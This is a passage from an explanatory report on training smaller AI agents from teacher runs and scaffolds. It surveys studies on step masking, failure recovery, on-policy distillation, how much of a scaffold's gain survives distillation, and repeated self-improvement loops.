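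With 5,000 successful and 5,000 masked failed runs, the student solved 32.2 percent of the issues. This was 1.3 points more than when the failures were discarded, a small but statistically significant gain. Labelling the runs cost $660. On 444 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, Claude, the critic, found only 28 percent of the harmful ones. Also masking the steps it flagged in successful runs made the student worse (29.4 percent), probably because many of those steps were fine.

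Step masking can't do much for a task that the teacher never comes close to solving. *FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) addresses such tasks. Its teacher, Kimi K2.6, attempted each of 2,401 tasks five times and failed every time on 832 of them. Ordinary rejection sampling would leave these tasks out of the training data, although the teacher would solve some of them with more attempts.

For each of these tasks, an agent read the failed runs, the test results and the correct fix. It then wrote general advice on investigating that kind of problem, such as checking every place that uses a renamed variable. A second model rejected advice that gave away the fix. The teacher tried again with the advice in its instructions and solved more than 26 percent of the failed tasks, nearly twice as many as it solved with five further attempts without advice. Lv and colleagues then deleted the advice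 from the successful runs and trained the student on them.

A student model with 4 billion weights solved 59.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified when trained on the ordinary successes, and 66.2 percent when the recovered runs were added. The recovered runs added only about 14 percent more tasks to the training set, so the hard tasks appear to be unusually valuable.

Lv and colleagues also tried hints about the specific bug, much like the hints in STaR. These rescued more tasks than the general advice but produced a weaker student, which scored 63.8 percent. This is probably because an agent with a specific hint goes straight to the right file. Once the hint is removed from the record, the student has only what looks like a lucky guess to learn from. An agent given general advice still has to investigate, and the student can imitate that investigation. However, the filter for leaked fixes caught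 only 78 percent of the leaks that human reviewers had agreed on, so some of the general advice may have worked as a hint too.

### Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning

Most of these students learned by SFT alone. *Marathoner* and many other projects add RL, usually after SFT because RL needs some successes to start from. Common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, so a group in which every attempt fails provides no information. With eight attempts per task, about half of the groups contain a success when the success rate is 8 percent, but fewer than one in a hundred do when it is 0.1 percent.

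*EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes an extreme case, a model with 9 billion weights that controls a simulated robot. Before training, the model failed all 100 test cases because it could not produce a correctly formatted command. SFT on 1,475 examples from a teacher fixed the format and raised the score to 14. RL then raised it to 84. Although SFT added far fewer points than RL, RL would have had nothing to reward without it.

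A model that already succeeds sometimes can skip SFT. In *CODESCOUT*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the part of a project that a bug report refers to. They trained the models with 4 and 14 billion weights directly with RL. Their 1.7-billion-weight model scored close to zero, so they first fine-tuned it on 4,000 perfect runs by the trained 14-billion-weight model.

For *Marathoner*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the 40,820 successful runs for five epochs, then ran RL on 8,000 tasks with eight attempts per task. The whole project used 32 chips. The scores below are for the models running in Claude Code, and the last column shows the share of the student's original deficit that training removed.

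| Benchmark | Before training | After SFT and RL | Kimi K3 (teacher) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.8 | 77.5 | 86.2 | 79% |
| NL2Repo | 17.9 | 34.7 | 48.9 | 54% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 27.3 | 57.2 | 86.4 | 51% |
| FrontierSWE | 10.2 | 26.4 | 79.8 | 23% |
| SWE-Marathon | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 | 23% |

The student came close to its teacher on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are mostly short repairs, but stayed far behind on FrontierSWE and SWE-Marathon, whose tasks are very long and difficult projects. These two benchmarks have only 17 and 20 tasks, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is too large to be noise. SWE-bench Verified scores alone would therefore overstate how much of a frontier model's ability a model with 9 billion weights can absorb for the long jobs that *Marathoner* was designed for.

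### Correcting the student's own attempts

When a student trained only on its teacher's runs makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it ends up in a situation that its training data never covered, and it may then make more mistakes. If it makes such a mistake on 2 percent of its steps, the chance of at least one in a 50-step run is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

RL avoids this because the student practises on its own attempts, but a long run then gets a single score at the end. On-policy distillation also uses the student's attempts and gives a score for every token. The student attempts a task, and the teacher calculates how probable it would have found each token that the student wrote. In the version that *GLM-5* (2026) describes, the score of token *yₜ* is

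log [ π_teacher(*yₜ* | *hₜ*) / π_student(*yₜ* | *hₜ*) ].

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes that token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student gives it 0.5, the score is about −2.3. The expected score is at most zero, and it equals zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Because every token provides information, GLM-5's developers needed one attempt per prompt at this stage, compared with 32 in their RL for reasoning.

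The method requires the teacher model's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write. Companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide these probabilities, so developers use the method with teachers whose weights they have.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests a simpler remedy that needs only the teacher's text. The researchers first trained a student on complete teacher runs. They then let the student attempt tasks, stopped it at a random step, and had the teacher take over for a few steps. They added those steps to the training data so that the student could learn how to continue from situations it gets into itself.

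On command-line tasks, the researchers compared this approach with buying more complete runs. One student trained on all 15,209 complete runs available. For the other, they used a tenth of those runs to train an initial student, then trained the final student on 760 complete runs and 760 three-step continuations. The second student scored 5.4 points higher, and the teacher's work cost 83 percent less. The benchmark has only 70 tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 10.4 points, so the saving is much more certain than the improvement. On questions that require searching Wikipedia, two-step continuations beat the best student trained on complete runs by half a point, at 20 percent lower cost. In a simulated household, the advantage was not statistically significant.

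A single teacher step was usually too short. On the command-line tasks, using three steps scored 7.8 points higher than using one, perhaps because one step can reveal a mistake but rarely shows how to recover from it. Letting the teacher continue to the end added little, since the later steps again come from situations that only the teacher reaches. Discarding continuations that ended in failure also made no clear difference, which agrees with the results of *SERA*.

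The paper also compares short continuations with methods that need more computing. In the household simulation, continuations used 0.67 chip-hours and reached 77 percent on unfamiliar houses, while on-policy distillation peaked at 73 percent in a run of 9.9 chip-hours. On the Wikipedia questions, RL needed about five times as much computing as continuations to reach the same accuracy. According to the conference abstract of *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, students trained on continuations also improved faster at the start of later RL, so a developer can use both. The students were small, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and each went through only one round of continuations. Developers of much larger models have tended to choose on-policy distillation, and these results can't show that they are mistaken.

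### What the laboratories publish

Several developers of large models with public weights describe this step in some detail. *GLM-5* reports more than 10,000 software-engineering environments with automatic checks. Its developers used rejection sampling to improve the SFT data, and they kept the erroneous parts of agent runs but masked them, much as in step rejection fine-tuning. For RL in mathematics and science, they chose problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. Using rivals' models to select tasks is a milder form of the borrowing that has since become a political dispute.

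These developers also use on-policy distillation in different ways. GLM-5 began to lose skills from earlier rounds of RL after several rounds on different subjects, so its developers used saved versions of the model as teachers to restore them. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers trained separate specialists by SFT and RL, then trained one model to match all of them. This replaced a stage of mixed RL in their previous recipe. Qwen3's developers used larger Qwen models to teach smaller ones, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model meant to run on a user's own device, trained with SFT, then on-policy distillation, then RL.

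In GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, the teachers came from the developer's own training process, and the final model combined abilities that related models had already gained through RL. This is closer to self-distillation than to *SERA*'s method.

Developers also use agent runs in training before fine-tuning. Both *GLM-5* and *DeepSeek-V4* mention agent data in mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and the final tuning. For GLM-5, this stage covered about 1.55 trillion tokens, including code and long documents, and the share of synthetic agent runs rose towards the end. The computation used in mid-training is part of the main training run under almost any definition, unlike a small fine-tuning job that somebody does later.

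The developers of closed models say much less. Zhang and colleagues write that developers rarely disclose the methods that let models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 work for days. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) makes the same complaint about strong agent models in general and gives it as a reason for publishing a complete recipe. Outsiders can look up the teacher, the number of successful runs and the number of RL tasks for *Marathoner*, but they usually have to guess at all of these for the strongest closed models. They therefore can't tell how much of each new model's improvement came from the previous model's runs.

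## How much of a scaffold's gain survives once the scaffold is removed?

Most of the students described so far learned from a stronger model, so their gains mix the teacher's ability with whatever the scaffold added. Separating the two takes three scores for the same base model: *S₀* in a plain scaffold, *S₁* in a better scaffold, and *S₂* back in the plain scaffold, after training on runs that the better scaffold helped to produce. The share of the scaffold's gain that survives is

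(*S₂* − *S₀*) / (*S₁* − *S₀*).

A share of 100 percent means that the trained model does as well without the better scaffold as the untrained model did with it. The share can exceed 100 percent, because training may also teach things that the scaffold didn't supply. Two studies from autumn 2026 report all three scores, and the share was 114 percent in one and about 40 percent in the other.

### Corrections that the student can carry out

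The higher figure comes from *Harness-Zero*, in which Ye and colleagues worked on three kinds of task: editing spreadsheets, operating simulated apps (the AppWorld benchmark), and retrosynthesis, or working out the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product. For each kind, Kimi K3 used the failures of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to build a specialised scaffold over three rounds. These scaffolds contain extra tools, written instructions, notes on common mistakes, and automatic checks that block bad actions. The plain scaffold has a single tool, which runs commands on the computer.

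Runs recorded in the specialised scaffold make poor training data because they are full of calls to tools that the student won't have later. Ye and colleagues therefore added a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol. The student works in the plain scaffold and proposes one step at a time. The reviewer compares each proposal with a private copy of the specialised scaffold's guidance, then passes it or replaces it with the smallest correction that the student could have made itself. Only the resulting step runs and enters the training record.

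For example, many spreadsheet tasks come with a few cells already filled in as examples, and agents often overwrite them. The specialised scaffold compares the file before and after the work, and blocks the agent from finishing if an example has changed. The reviewer can't make this comparison itself because it has no access to the student's files. When the student tries to finish without checking, the reviewer replaces the student's final message with a command that does the check. The command and its result then appear in the record as if the student had chosen to run it.

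Ye and colleagues collected 1,269 reviewed runs (487 for spreadsheets, 282 for AppWorld and 500 for chemistry) and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on them. The scores are in percent:

| Test | Untrained, plain scaffold | Untrained, specialised scaffold | Trained on one field, plain scaffold | Trained on all three, plain scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| AppWorld | 26.8 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 39.3 |
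| Retrosynthesis | 12.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| Average | 23.3 | 41.7 | 44.3 | 35.8 |

The average of 44.3 combines three separate students, each trained on one field. A single student trained on all 1,269 runs averaged 35.8, so 68 percent of the scaffold's gain survived instead of 114 percent. The 68 percent figure is fairer for anyone who wants one general-purpose model, although Ye and colleagues expect more data and a better mixture to narrow the difference.

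The spreadsheet and chemistry tests have only 100 tasks each, which gives a standard error of up to 5 points per score, and AppWorld has only 56 scenarios. The students clearly improved on the untrained model, but it is less certain that they beat the specialised scaffold on spreadsheets or fell short of it in chemistry.

Some of the improvement also had nothing to do with the scaffold. On AppWorld, Ye and colleagues used ordinary rejection sampling to fine-tune the student on its own runs in the plain scaffold, without a reviewer or guidance. The student reached 50.0 percent, slightly more than the untrained model scored with the specialised scaffold. The same method gave 31 percent on spreadsheets, which is no gain, and 14 percent in chemistry. Comparing reviewers with and without the guidance gives a better estimate of its contribution. Students trained on runs from a reviewer without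 it scored 15.2 points lower on average across the three tests.

### Why copying the scaffolded runs failed

For chemistry, Ye and colleagues compared six sources of training trajectories. They trained each student on one attempt at each of the same 500 tasks, including failed attempts, and then tested it in the plain scaffold. The untrained model scored 12 percent.

| Source of the runs | Runs that succeeded | Student's score |
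|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, plain scaffold | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, specialised scaffold | 62.0% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, specialised scaffold | 39.4% | 12% |
| Reviewed, reviewer has no guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| Reviewed, reviewer has the correct answer | 98.6% | 15% |
| Reviewed, reviewer has the scaffold's guidance | 59.4% | 30% |

The student that scored 3 percent kept calling tools that were no longer available, and many of its attempts ran out of turns. The *SERA* student that looked for a missing "submit" tool in Claude Code had a mild form of the same problem. Reviewers who knew the answer produced almost perfect runs, but students learned very little from them, probably for the same reason as with the bug-specific hints in *FailForge*.

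Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's plain runs produced no gain, which is more surprising because both *SERA* and *Marathoner* got large gains from plain teacher runs. But *Marathoner* used about 80 times as many runs, and a few hundred may be too few. Plain teacher runs also rarely show how to recover from mistakes such as repeating the same command, which may be another reason. On spreadsheet tasks, training on 487 plain teacher runs lowered the student's score from 31 to 20 percent, and the student repeated an identical command at least five times in 13 percent of its test runs. None of the students trained on guided reviews got stuck this way on these tasks.

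Ye and colleagues credit the method's success partly to starting the runs from the student's own behaviour. That is plausible for AppWorld, where the reviewer replaced only 15 percent of the steps. In chemistry the reviewer replaced 88 percent of the steps and wrote 94 percent of the text, so those runs were mostly GPT-5.6 Sol's work. They differed from its plain runs mainly in the guidance it received. None of the six conditions had GPT-5.6 Sol work alone with that guidance and only a command line, so step-by-step review may have been unnecessary in chemistry.

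### A student that falls short

Gai and colleagues found that a much smaller share of the gain survived. Their most realistic experiment uses competition mathematics problems and Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that solves about 31 percent of them in one attempt. The scaffold is the tree of calls mentioned earlier, in which the model combines its own independent solutions level by level until one remains. With four branches at each of three levels, this takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls and raises accuracy to 43.6 percent.

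They then fine-tuned the same model, as a student, on transcripts of trees that ended in a correct answer. The student had to write the whole transcript in one pass, including every attempt and then the final solution. For small trees, it kept most of the scaffold's gain. As the trees grew, the scaffold continued to improve, but the student levelled off near 36 percent, and students trained on three-level trees collapsed. Measured against the 85-call tree, about 40 percent of the gain survived.

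More training data, more passes over it and different data mixtures did not close the gap. Training more of the model's weights added only about 2 points. A student with 4 billion weights instead of 1.7 billion overtook the scaffold. Gai and colleagues conclude that the smaller student lacked the capacity to do what the scaffold does. This is reasonable, but a larger model presumably starts out better at mathematics, so its higher score doesn't by itself show that it learned more from the scaffold.

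Two toy problems give cleaner evidence because the researchers trained every model for them from scratch. One was producing strings of correctly matched brackets, and the other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target. The base models had only 680,000 weights, and the scaffolds were search programs that explore several moves and back out of bad ones. A student of the same size, fine-tuned on the search transcripts, ended up about as good as the base model and well below the search. Giving it twenty times as many transcripts barely changed that. Larger students did better. With one Sokoban scaffold they overtook the search, and with another they still trailed it, though the gap shrank from 65 points to 13.

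A simpler scaffold was easier to distill. In the bracket task, Gai and colleagues tried one that only deletes the last four symbols when a checker reports a mistake and lets the model write them again. The student learned to issue its own delete commands and reached 97 percent on familiar strings, against 99.6 percent for the scaffold with a perfect checker. On strings with an unfamiliar mix of brackets, it reached only 68 percent, against 87 percent for the scaffold. Without the checker, the student often failed to detect mistakes that it should have deleted.

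### Why a short answer can't replace a long search

Gai and colleagues also prove that some scaffolds do things that a certain kind of student cannot reproduce, however well it is trained. The proof uses the simple problem of deciding whether a map of one-way streets contains any route from *s* to *t*.

A single step is trivial because the model only has to look up one entry in a table to find out whether a street leads directly from *u* to *v*. A scaffold can solve the whole problem using only these lookups. It keeps a list of the places it has reached, uses the model to find new places one street away, adds them to the list and repeats until it finds no more. On a map with *N* places, this takes at most *N*² calls to the model and a list of *N* entries, stored outside the model.

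The student has to answer from the map alone. A transformer, the design behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Earlier work showed that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a circuit of constant depth can do the same computation. Depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output, so such a circuit can do many things in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence, however large the map. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates, which may include gates that take majority votes.

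A little written reasoning doesn't help. Suppose the student may write *c* · log₂ *n* tokens before answering, where *n* is the length of the input and *c* is any constant. If there are *k* different tokens, the number of possible texts is

*k*^(*c* log₂ *n*) = *n*^(*c* log₂ *k*),

which grows only polynomially with *n*. A circuit can therefore hold a separate checker for every possible text, run all of them at once, and accept if any text is both what the model would have written and ends in "yes". This adds two layers of gates, so the student is still in TC⁰.

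The last step uses the known fact that the street-map problem is complete for a class called NL. This class contains every problem that a machine can solve with a tiny memory if it always guesses right, and very shallow circuits can translate any of those problems into a street map. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the street-map problem, they could therefore solve everything in NL. The theorem assumes that they cannot, as complexity theorists widely believe. Under that assumption, no student of this kind can answer correctly for all maps, while the scaffold always does.

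The theorem's most important restriction is its limit on the length of the student's reasoning. A map with 1,000 places takes about a million bits to write down, and log₂ of a million is about 20, so with *c* = 10 the student gets about 200 tokens. The scaffold may need up to a million lookups. Current reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens, and a model that can write enough can carry out the search in its written reasoning. Gai and colleagues saw this in a 20-step arithmetic task. A small model trained to write out only some of the steps fell far short of its scaffold, but one trained to write 19 or 20 of them matched it.

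The theorem also concerns all inputs as their size grows without limit. It doesn't establish whether a model can handle the maps or software bugs that people actually have, and it doesn't cover a student that can write and run a ten-line search program.

### Do the two results conflict?

I see no contradiction between them, because the students worked under very different conditions.

Ye and colleagues' student could still run commands, read the results and try again, and it could reason before each step. Its training runs averaged about 19 steps on AppWorld, 6 on spreadsheets and 4 in chemistry. Gai and colleagues switched off their mathematics model's reasoning mode and gave it one pass with no tools. Their theorem doesn't apply to a student that can store intermediate results in a file.

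The scaffolds also differed in how much computation they added. Most of what Ye and colleagues distilled was advice on procedure, such as inspecting a file before editing it, which takes a few extra commands. The 85-call tree used far more computation, and its student had to fit all of it into one text. When the tree was small, Gai and colleagues also found that most of the gain survived. AlphaGo Zero fits the same pattern, because its network plays far worse when it picks a move in one pass than when it uses search.

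The other large difference is help from stronger models. Ye and colleagues had Kimi K3 write the specialised scaffolds and GPT-5.6 Sol do the reviewing, both much stronger than the student, while Gai and colleagues used no stronger model. In chemistry, the student learned nothing from a reviewer without guidance, so GPT-5.6 Sol's ability alone can't explain the result, but a weak reviewer might have ruined it. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reviewed its own chemistry work with the guidance, without any training, it scored 36 percent, against 48 percent with the specialised scaffold attached directly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 60 percent as its own reviewer and 56 percent with the scaffold attached. A strong model might therefore be able to supply its own corrections, though Ye and colleagues did not train one on them.

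For a very capable small model, transcript length may be an obstacle. Gai and colleagues tested tree scaffolds on QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion weights built to write Olympiad proofs. Trees of five to seven calls didn't clearly improve its results, but a tree of 40 calls did. The transcript of the larger tree ran to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the model's context window. No student could learn to write all of that out, so a developer would have to train on a shorter extract, such as the final proof.

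### Debates and written instructions

*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distilled debates into a single model. In each debate, five copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers for up to three rounds. The distilled model then has to answer alone, without tools or memory. Across many combinations of models and tests, distillation improved the single model by 4.8 percent on average, slightly less than the debate itself did.

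However, most of those students learned from a larger model. When Qwen3-8B learned from debates among copies of itself, the best method raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 88.2 to 88.5 percent, and its score on medical exam questions from 59.7 to 59.8 percent. Training it simply to imitate the debaters' reasoning lowered the mathematics score in every case. Gemma-7B, a weaker model from another family, rose from 51 to 75 percent on GSM8K after training on Qwen3-8B's debates. Most of the large gains in *AgentArk* therefore seem to come from transferring one model's ability to another, with the debate adding little. The tests may also have been too easy for debate to help Qwen3-8B much. Using 10 or 20 debaters instead of five helped a student with 8 billion weights a little but did not help one with 0.6 billion, which again suggests a limit on what small students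 can learn.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScaffold*, got a clearer gain without a stronger teacher. Their scaffold consists of short written instructions, called skills, which Qwen3-8B writes for itself during RL. It first attempts a task several times without help, then writes candidate skills based on what worked and what didn't. To choose among them, the training program calculates *d*(*s*, *τ*), the amount by which skill *s* raises the model's average log-probability per token for a recorded attempt *τ*. If some attempts succeeded and others failed, the skill's score is

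½ · (average *d* over successes) − ½ · (average *d* over failures).

A good skill makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. If the best skill has a positive score, the model makes further attempts with it. RL uses all the attempts together. The model has no skills available at test time.

In a simulated household, the trained model completed 94.8 percent of tasks, compared with 85.6 percent after ordinary RL. In a simulated online shop, it reached 45.1 percent, compared with 36.5 percent. When the model learned to write skills but never used them in its attempts, it scored 90.3 and 41.5 percent, keeping about half of each gain. Using the skills therefore accounts for roughly 4 points. The skills helped most on tasks where every unaided attempt had failed, raising success on those tasks by 21 points during household training.

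A model can also come to depend on its skills. Zhong and colleagues tested a rival method, Evolving-RL, which scored 41.8 percent on the shopping tasks with its skills and 27.7 percent without them. On the household tasks, its score rose from 74.8 to 77.0 percent when they removed the skills, so this dependence doesn't always develop. To show that their own model had absorbed its skills, they picked tasks on which skills had helped early in training and retested the model on them later without skills. Success rose by 17 to 65 points, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary training would also have raised success on those tasks, so the comparison with plain RL is better evidence.

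### Moving to a different scaffold

Even if a gain is in the weights, it may appear only in the scaffold used for training. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They used RL to train two versions of Qwen3-8B on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 coding tasks in four scaffolds. For one version, the training program compared each attempt only with others in the same scaffold, while for the other it compared attempts at the same task across all four.

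On SWE-bench Verified, RL raised the average score in the four training scaffolds by 0.48 and 0.77 points, and even the larger gain could be due to chance. In a fifth scaffold, not used in training, the score changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points. The choice of scaffold affected scores far more than RL did. Averaged over all versions of the model, the score was 2.1 percent in Aider and 9.3 percent in OpenHands, a difference of 7.1 points.

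These results are a weak test of whether gains carry over to other scaffolds. Training barely improved the model anywhere, so there was little gain to carry over, and a model that solves 2 to 9 percent of its tasks is much weaker than current agents. Weak models also seem unusually sensitive to their scaffold. Ye and colleagues found that Claude Code lowered the untrained Qwen3.5-9B's average from 23.3 to 15.9 percent, while Liu and Han found that stronger models performed about the same across scaffolds. The gain that Ebrahimi and colleagues got with a much better coding model did carry over to new scaffolds.

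Developers nonetheless take the problem seriously, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes RL across many deliberately small scaffolds to address it. *HarnessBandit* (2026) reports a modest benefit from training a 2-billion-parameter model in six scaffolds. On new tasks in a new scaffold, the model's average score improved, but the share of tasks it solved reliably stayed at 26.7 percent.

### Which kinds of help transfer

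Working procedures and checking habits transfer best. Ye and colleagues identified 28 behaviours that the untrained model showed on certain test tasks only with the specialised scaffold attached. After training, the student showed them without the scaffold in 82 percent of cases on average. It always looked at a spreadsheet before editing it, reloaded the file after saving, and checked its molecules with chemistry software. It was less consistent about listing several candidate reactions before choosing one (67 percent) or fetching every page of a long list in AppWorld (40 percent). These rates somewhat overstate the effect of training, because the untrained model would have shown some of these behaviours without the scaffold if the researchers had run it again.

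Whether a habit transfers depends partly on how the record presents it. If a scaffold rejects a draft answer and the agent then looks for more evidence, the rejection is part of the input. A student trained on that record learns what to do after a rejection, but not how to judge a draft. In *Harness Annealing*, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) rewrote such records so that the student has to produce the judgement as well. Their full scaffold for answering questions about software projects keeps notes, imposes an order of work and checks drafts. They trained the student on GPT-5.5's runs in this scaffold, then added runs from versions with first the checks, then the order of work and finally the notes removed.

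Some of the trained models did nearly as well with tools alone as the starting model did in the full scaffold. Training the 9-billion-parameter model through the second of three stages raised its tools-only scores on two tests by 5.0 and 3.1 points. Further training did not always help, and picking the best stage after seeing the results slightly overstates the method's benefit.

Once a student has such a habit, the original scaffold can interfere with it. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a student that learned to weigh possible criminal charges in legal cases. When the researchers reattached the scaffold, it supplied similar past cases that often pointed to an obvious but wrong charge. The next round of the loop would then need a different scaffold to improve the student.

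Specialised knowledge transfers less well, at least from a few hundred runs. The chemistry scaffold contained a library of known reaction types and rules about which ingredients chemists usually record. The student learned to propose and check candidates, but 500 runs can't cover much of that library. Ye and colleagues suggest using more runs or broader earlier training, so the limit seems to be the amount of data rather than what the weights can hold.

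Live tools and external memory don't transfer at all. A student can learn when to run a test, but it still needs a tool to run it. Ye and colleagues note that managing the context window is also hard to express as a student's action. Context management produced most of the gain from Lewis's scaffold. This is only slightly reassuring for anyone worried about copied weights, because the plain scaffold in *Harness-Zero* is one tool and a few lines of instructions, which anyone could rebuild in an afternoon.

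A student model keeps only part of the gain from a large search, and how much it keeps depends on how much computation it can do itself. Gai and colleagues narrowed the gap between the student and the search by using larger students and longer reasoning. Compute thresholds count the additional pre-training that a larger student needs, but not the additional compute that longer reasoning uses each time the model runs.

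## Does the gain keep growing when the loop is repeated?

A single round of the loop mostly reduces the compute needed to use an existing ability, because the scaffolded agent could already do the tasks that the model learns from. To improve far beyond its starting point, a model would need repeated rounds, each producing successes that the previous one could not. In most published experiments, a second round helps and later rounds add less. A few show improvement over five or more rounds, and in another the agent ended up far worse than it started. Nearly all of these experiments use models much smaller than the strongest current ones.

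In an early example, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (*Beyond Human Data*, 2023) ran ReST-EM, a loop much like STaR's, on Google's PaLM 2 models. On competition mathematics, the score kept rising for several rounds, but by less each time. On programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse, probably because it overfitted to a small set of problems.

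### Five rounds on web tasks

In *SCAFFOLD*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds on web browser tasks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read screenshots. After each round, they grouped successful runs that had similar instructions, and GPT-4o wrote short programs, called skills, that captured what the runs in a group had in common. Later skills can call earlier ones, so a skill that buys the cheapest item in a category uses an older skill that searches and filters. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the round's successful runs, marked to show which skills the agent had used, and ran it on the tasks again with the larger library of skills.

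On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, the final agent succeeded 42.7 percent of the time. The score was still rising in the fifth round, when the researchers stopped for lack of computing power. Other methods that save skills or routines levelled off after two or three rounds. The paper plots the score for each round but doesn't list the numbers, so it is hard to say how quickly the gains were shrinking.

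The library and the training seem to have helped each other. The agent reached 42.7 percent with both, 34.7 percent with the library but no fine-tuning, and 30.4 percent in a loop like STaR's, with fine-tuning but no library. The last score was the lowest because that loop solved fewer of the hard tasks and so had less to learn from. The final agent still uses its library, so 42.7 percent measures the model and the library together.

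He and colleagues do not describe separate training and test tasks for WebArena, so part of the rise may come from practising on the test tasks. But they held out three subject areas of another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. The agent scored 43.5 percent on these, compared with 26.3 percent for the best rival, so much of what it learned carries over to new websites.

### Changing the scaffold and the weights in turn

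In *SCAFFOLD* only the library grows. Several other projects from 2026 also rewrite the rest of the scaffold, on the theory that a better-trained model needs a different scaffold and that the new one will produce successes the old one could not.

In *Co-Harness*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a language model read failed runs, decide which part of the scaffold was at fault and propose a repair. They kept a repair only if it fixed the targeted failure without harming other tasks. The model then trained on successful runs in the repaired scaffold. They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on three mathematics competitions, with a Python interpreter as the tool. The average score was 58.5 percent before any training, 73.5 percent after one round and 78.9 percent after two.

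The second round therefore added about a third as much as the first. Part of the slowdown came from scores getting closer to 100 percent, but the second round also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors, 20 percent compared with 36 percent in the first. On one competition, the smaller model improved only from 84.0 to 84.7 percent in the second round, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it was near its limit. On another, the same model gained more in the second round than in the first. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the average is more informative than any single result.

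Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, ran more rounds, with models of 2 and 4 billion weights. In each cycle they trained the model on its own successful runs for a short time and then had Claude Opus 4.7 search for a better scaffold. They completed six cycles on questions that require searching Wikipedia, nine on mathematics and six on chess puzzles. The scores are in percent:

| Method | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
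|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold search only | 38.3 | 0.4 | 19.8 |
| Training only | 38.3 | 15.4 | 22.2 |
| All the training, then all the scaffold search | 43.0 | 15.6 | not tested |
| Short phases in turn | 48.3 | 24.8 | 29.8 |

In the mathematics results, searching for a better scaffold began to help only after one short phase of training. The untrained model ran out of space before finishing 96 percent of its answers, which no scaffold could fix. Doing all the training before the search worked much less well, because the model adapted closely to a scaffold that the researchers were about to replace.

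The gain stopped growing before the last cycle. Judging by the number of attempts used, the best score came in the fourth of six cycles on search questions and in the eighth of nine on mathematics. Kim and colleagues also picked each method's best point by its test score, which inflates the results for all of the methods. Some of the gain comes from a much stronger model repairing a poor scaffold, since the first one for search questions allowed the model only two turns and showed it one short passage.

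In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided when to change the scaffold of gpt-oss-120b and when to train the model. One task was to identify the criminal charge in Chinese court cases. Scaffold changes raised the score from 13.5 to 50.0 percent and then stopped helping. RL then raised it to 70.1 percent, but the RL attempts ran on the test cases themselves, so this is not a score on unseen cases. The system can alternate between the two methods, but the reported results describe a single switch from scaffold changes to training. They suggest that training can improve the score after scaffold changes stop helping, but they don't show whether a new scaffold would then help again.

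Alternating can also sharply lower the success rate. In *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), one model writes the scaffold and another does chores in a simulated household. When the researchers trained the two in long, separate phases, the success rate rose from 83.0 to 90.5 percent and then fell to 78.5, 48.5 and finally 31.5 percent.

To find the cause, Wu and colleagues tested solvers from two successive stages with and without the same scaffold. Between those stages, the solver's success rate without the scaffold fell from 82.5 to 48.0 percent, so most of the decline came from changes to its weights. The scaffold also became more harmful, lowering the success rate by 4 points for the earlier solver and 17 for the later one. In one task, the solver had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. A bug kept the scaffold from recording that the sponge was clean, so it kept telling the solver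 to clean it again. The later solver followed these instructions until it ran out of turns, although it finished the task in 14 turns without the scaffold. The earlier solver succeeded even with the scaffold. Wu and colleagues suspect that training on runs full of such bad advice helped make the solver worse.

They avoided the collapse by training the scaffold writer and the solver together, using the result of each attempt to update both. This reached 97.0 percent, compared with 89.5 percent for training the solver alone. *VACE* (2026) instead accepts a new scaffold only after testing it with the current model. So the collapse isn't inevitable, but the basic loop doesn't guarantee that a later round will preserve earlier gains. Ye and colleagues add that gains from training a model and scaffold together may depend on keeping that scaffold attached.

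### When the tasks run out

A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as the model improves. Once the model solves a task on every attempt, RL has no failures to compare with the successes, and fine-tuning mostly trains the model to do what it already does. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem because its opponent improved along with it. Software tasks don't involve an opponent, but a model can make new tasks for itself by breaking working programs.

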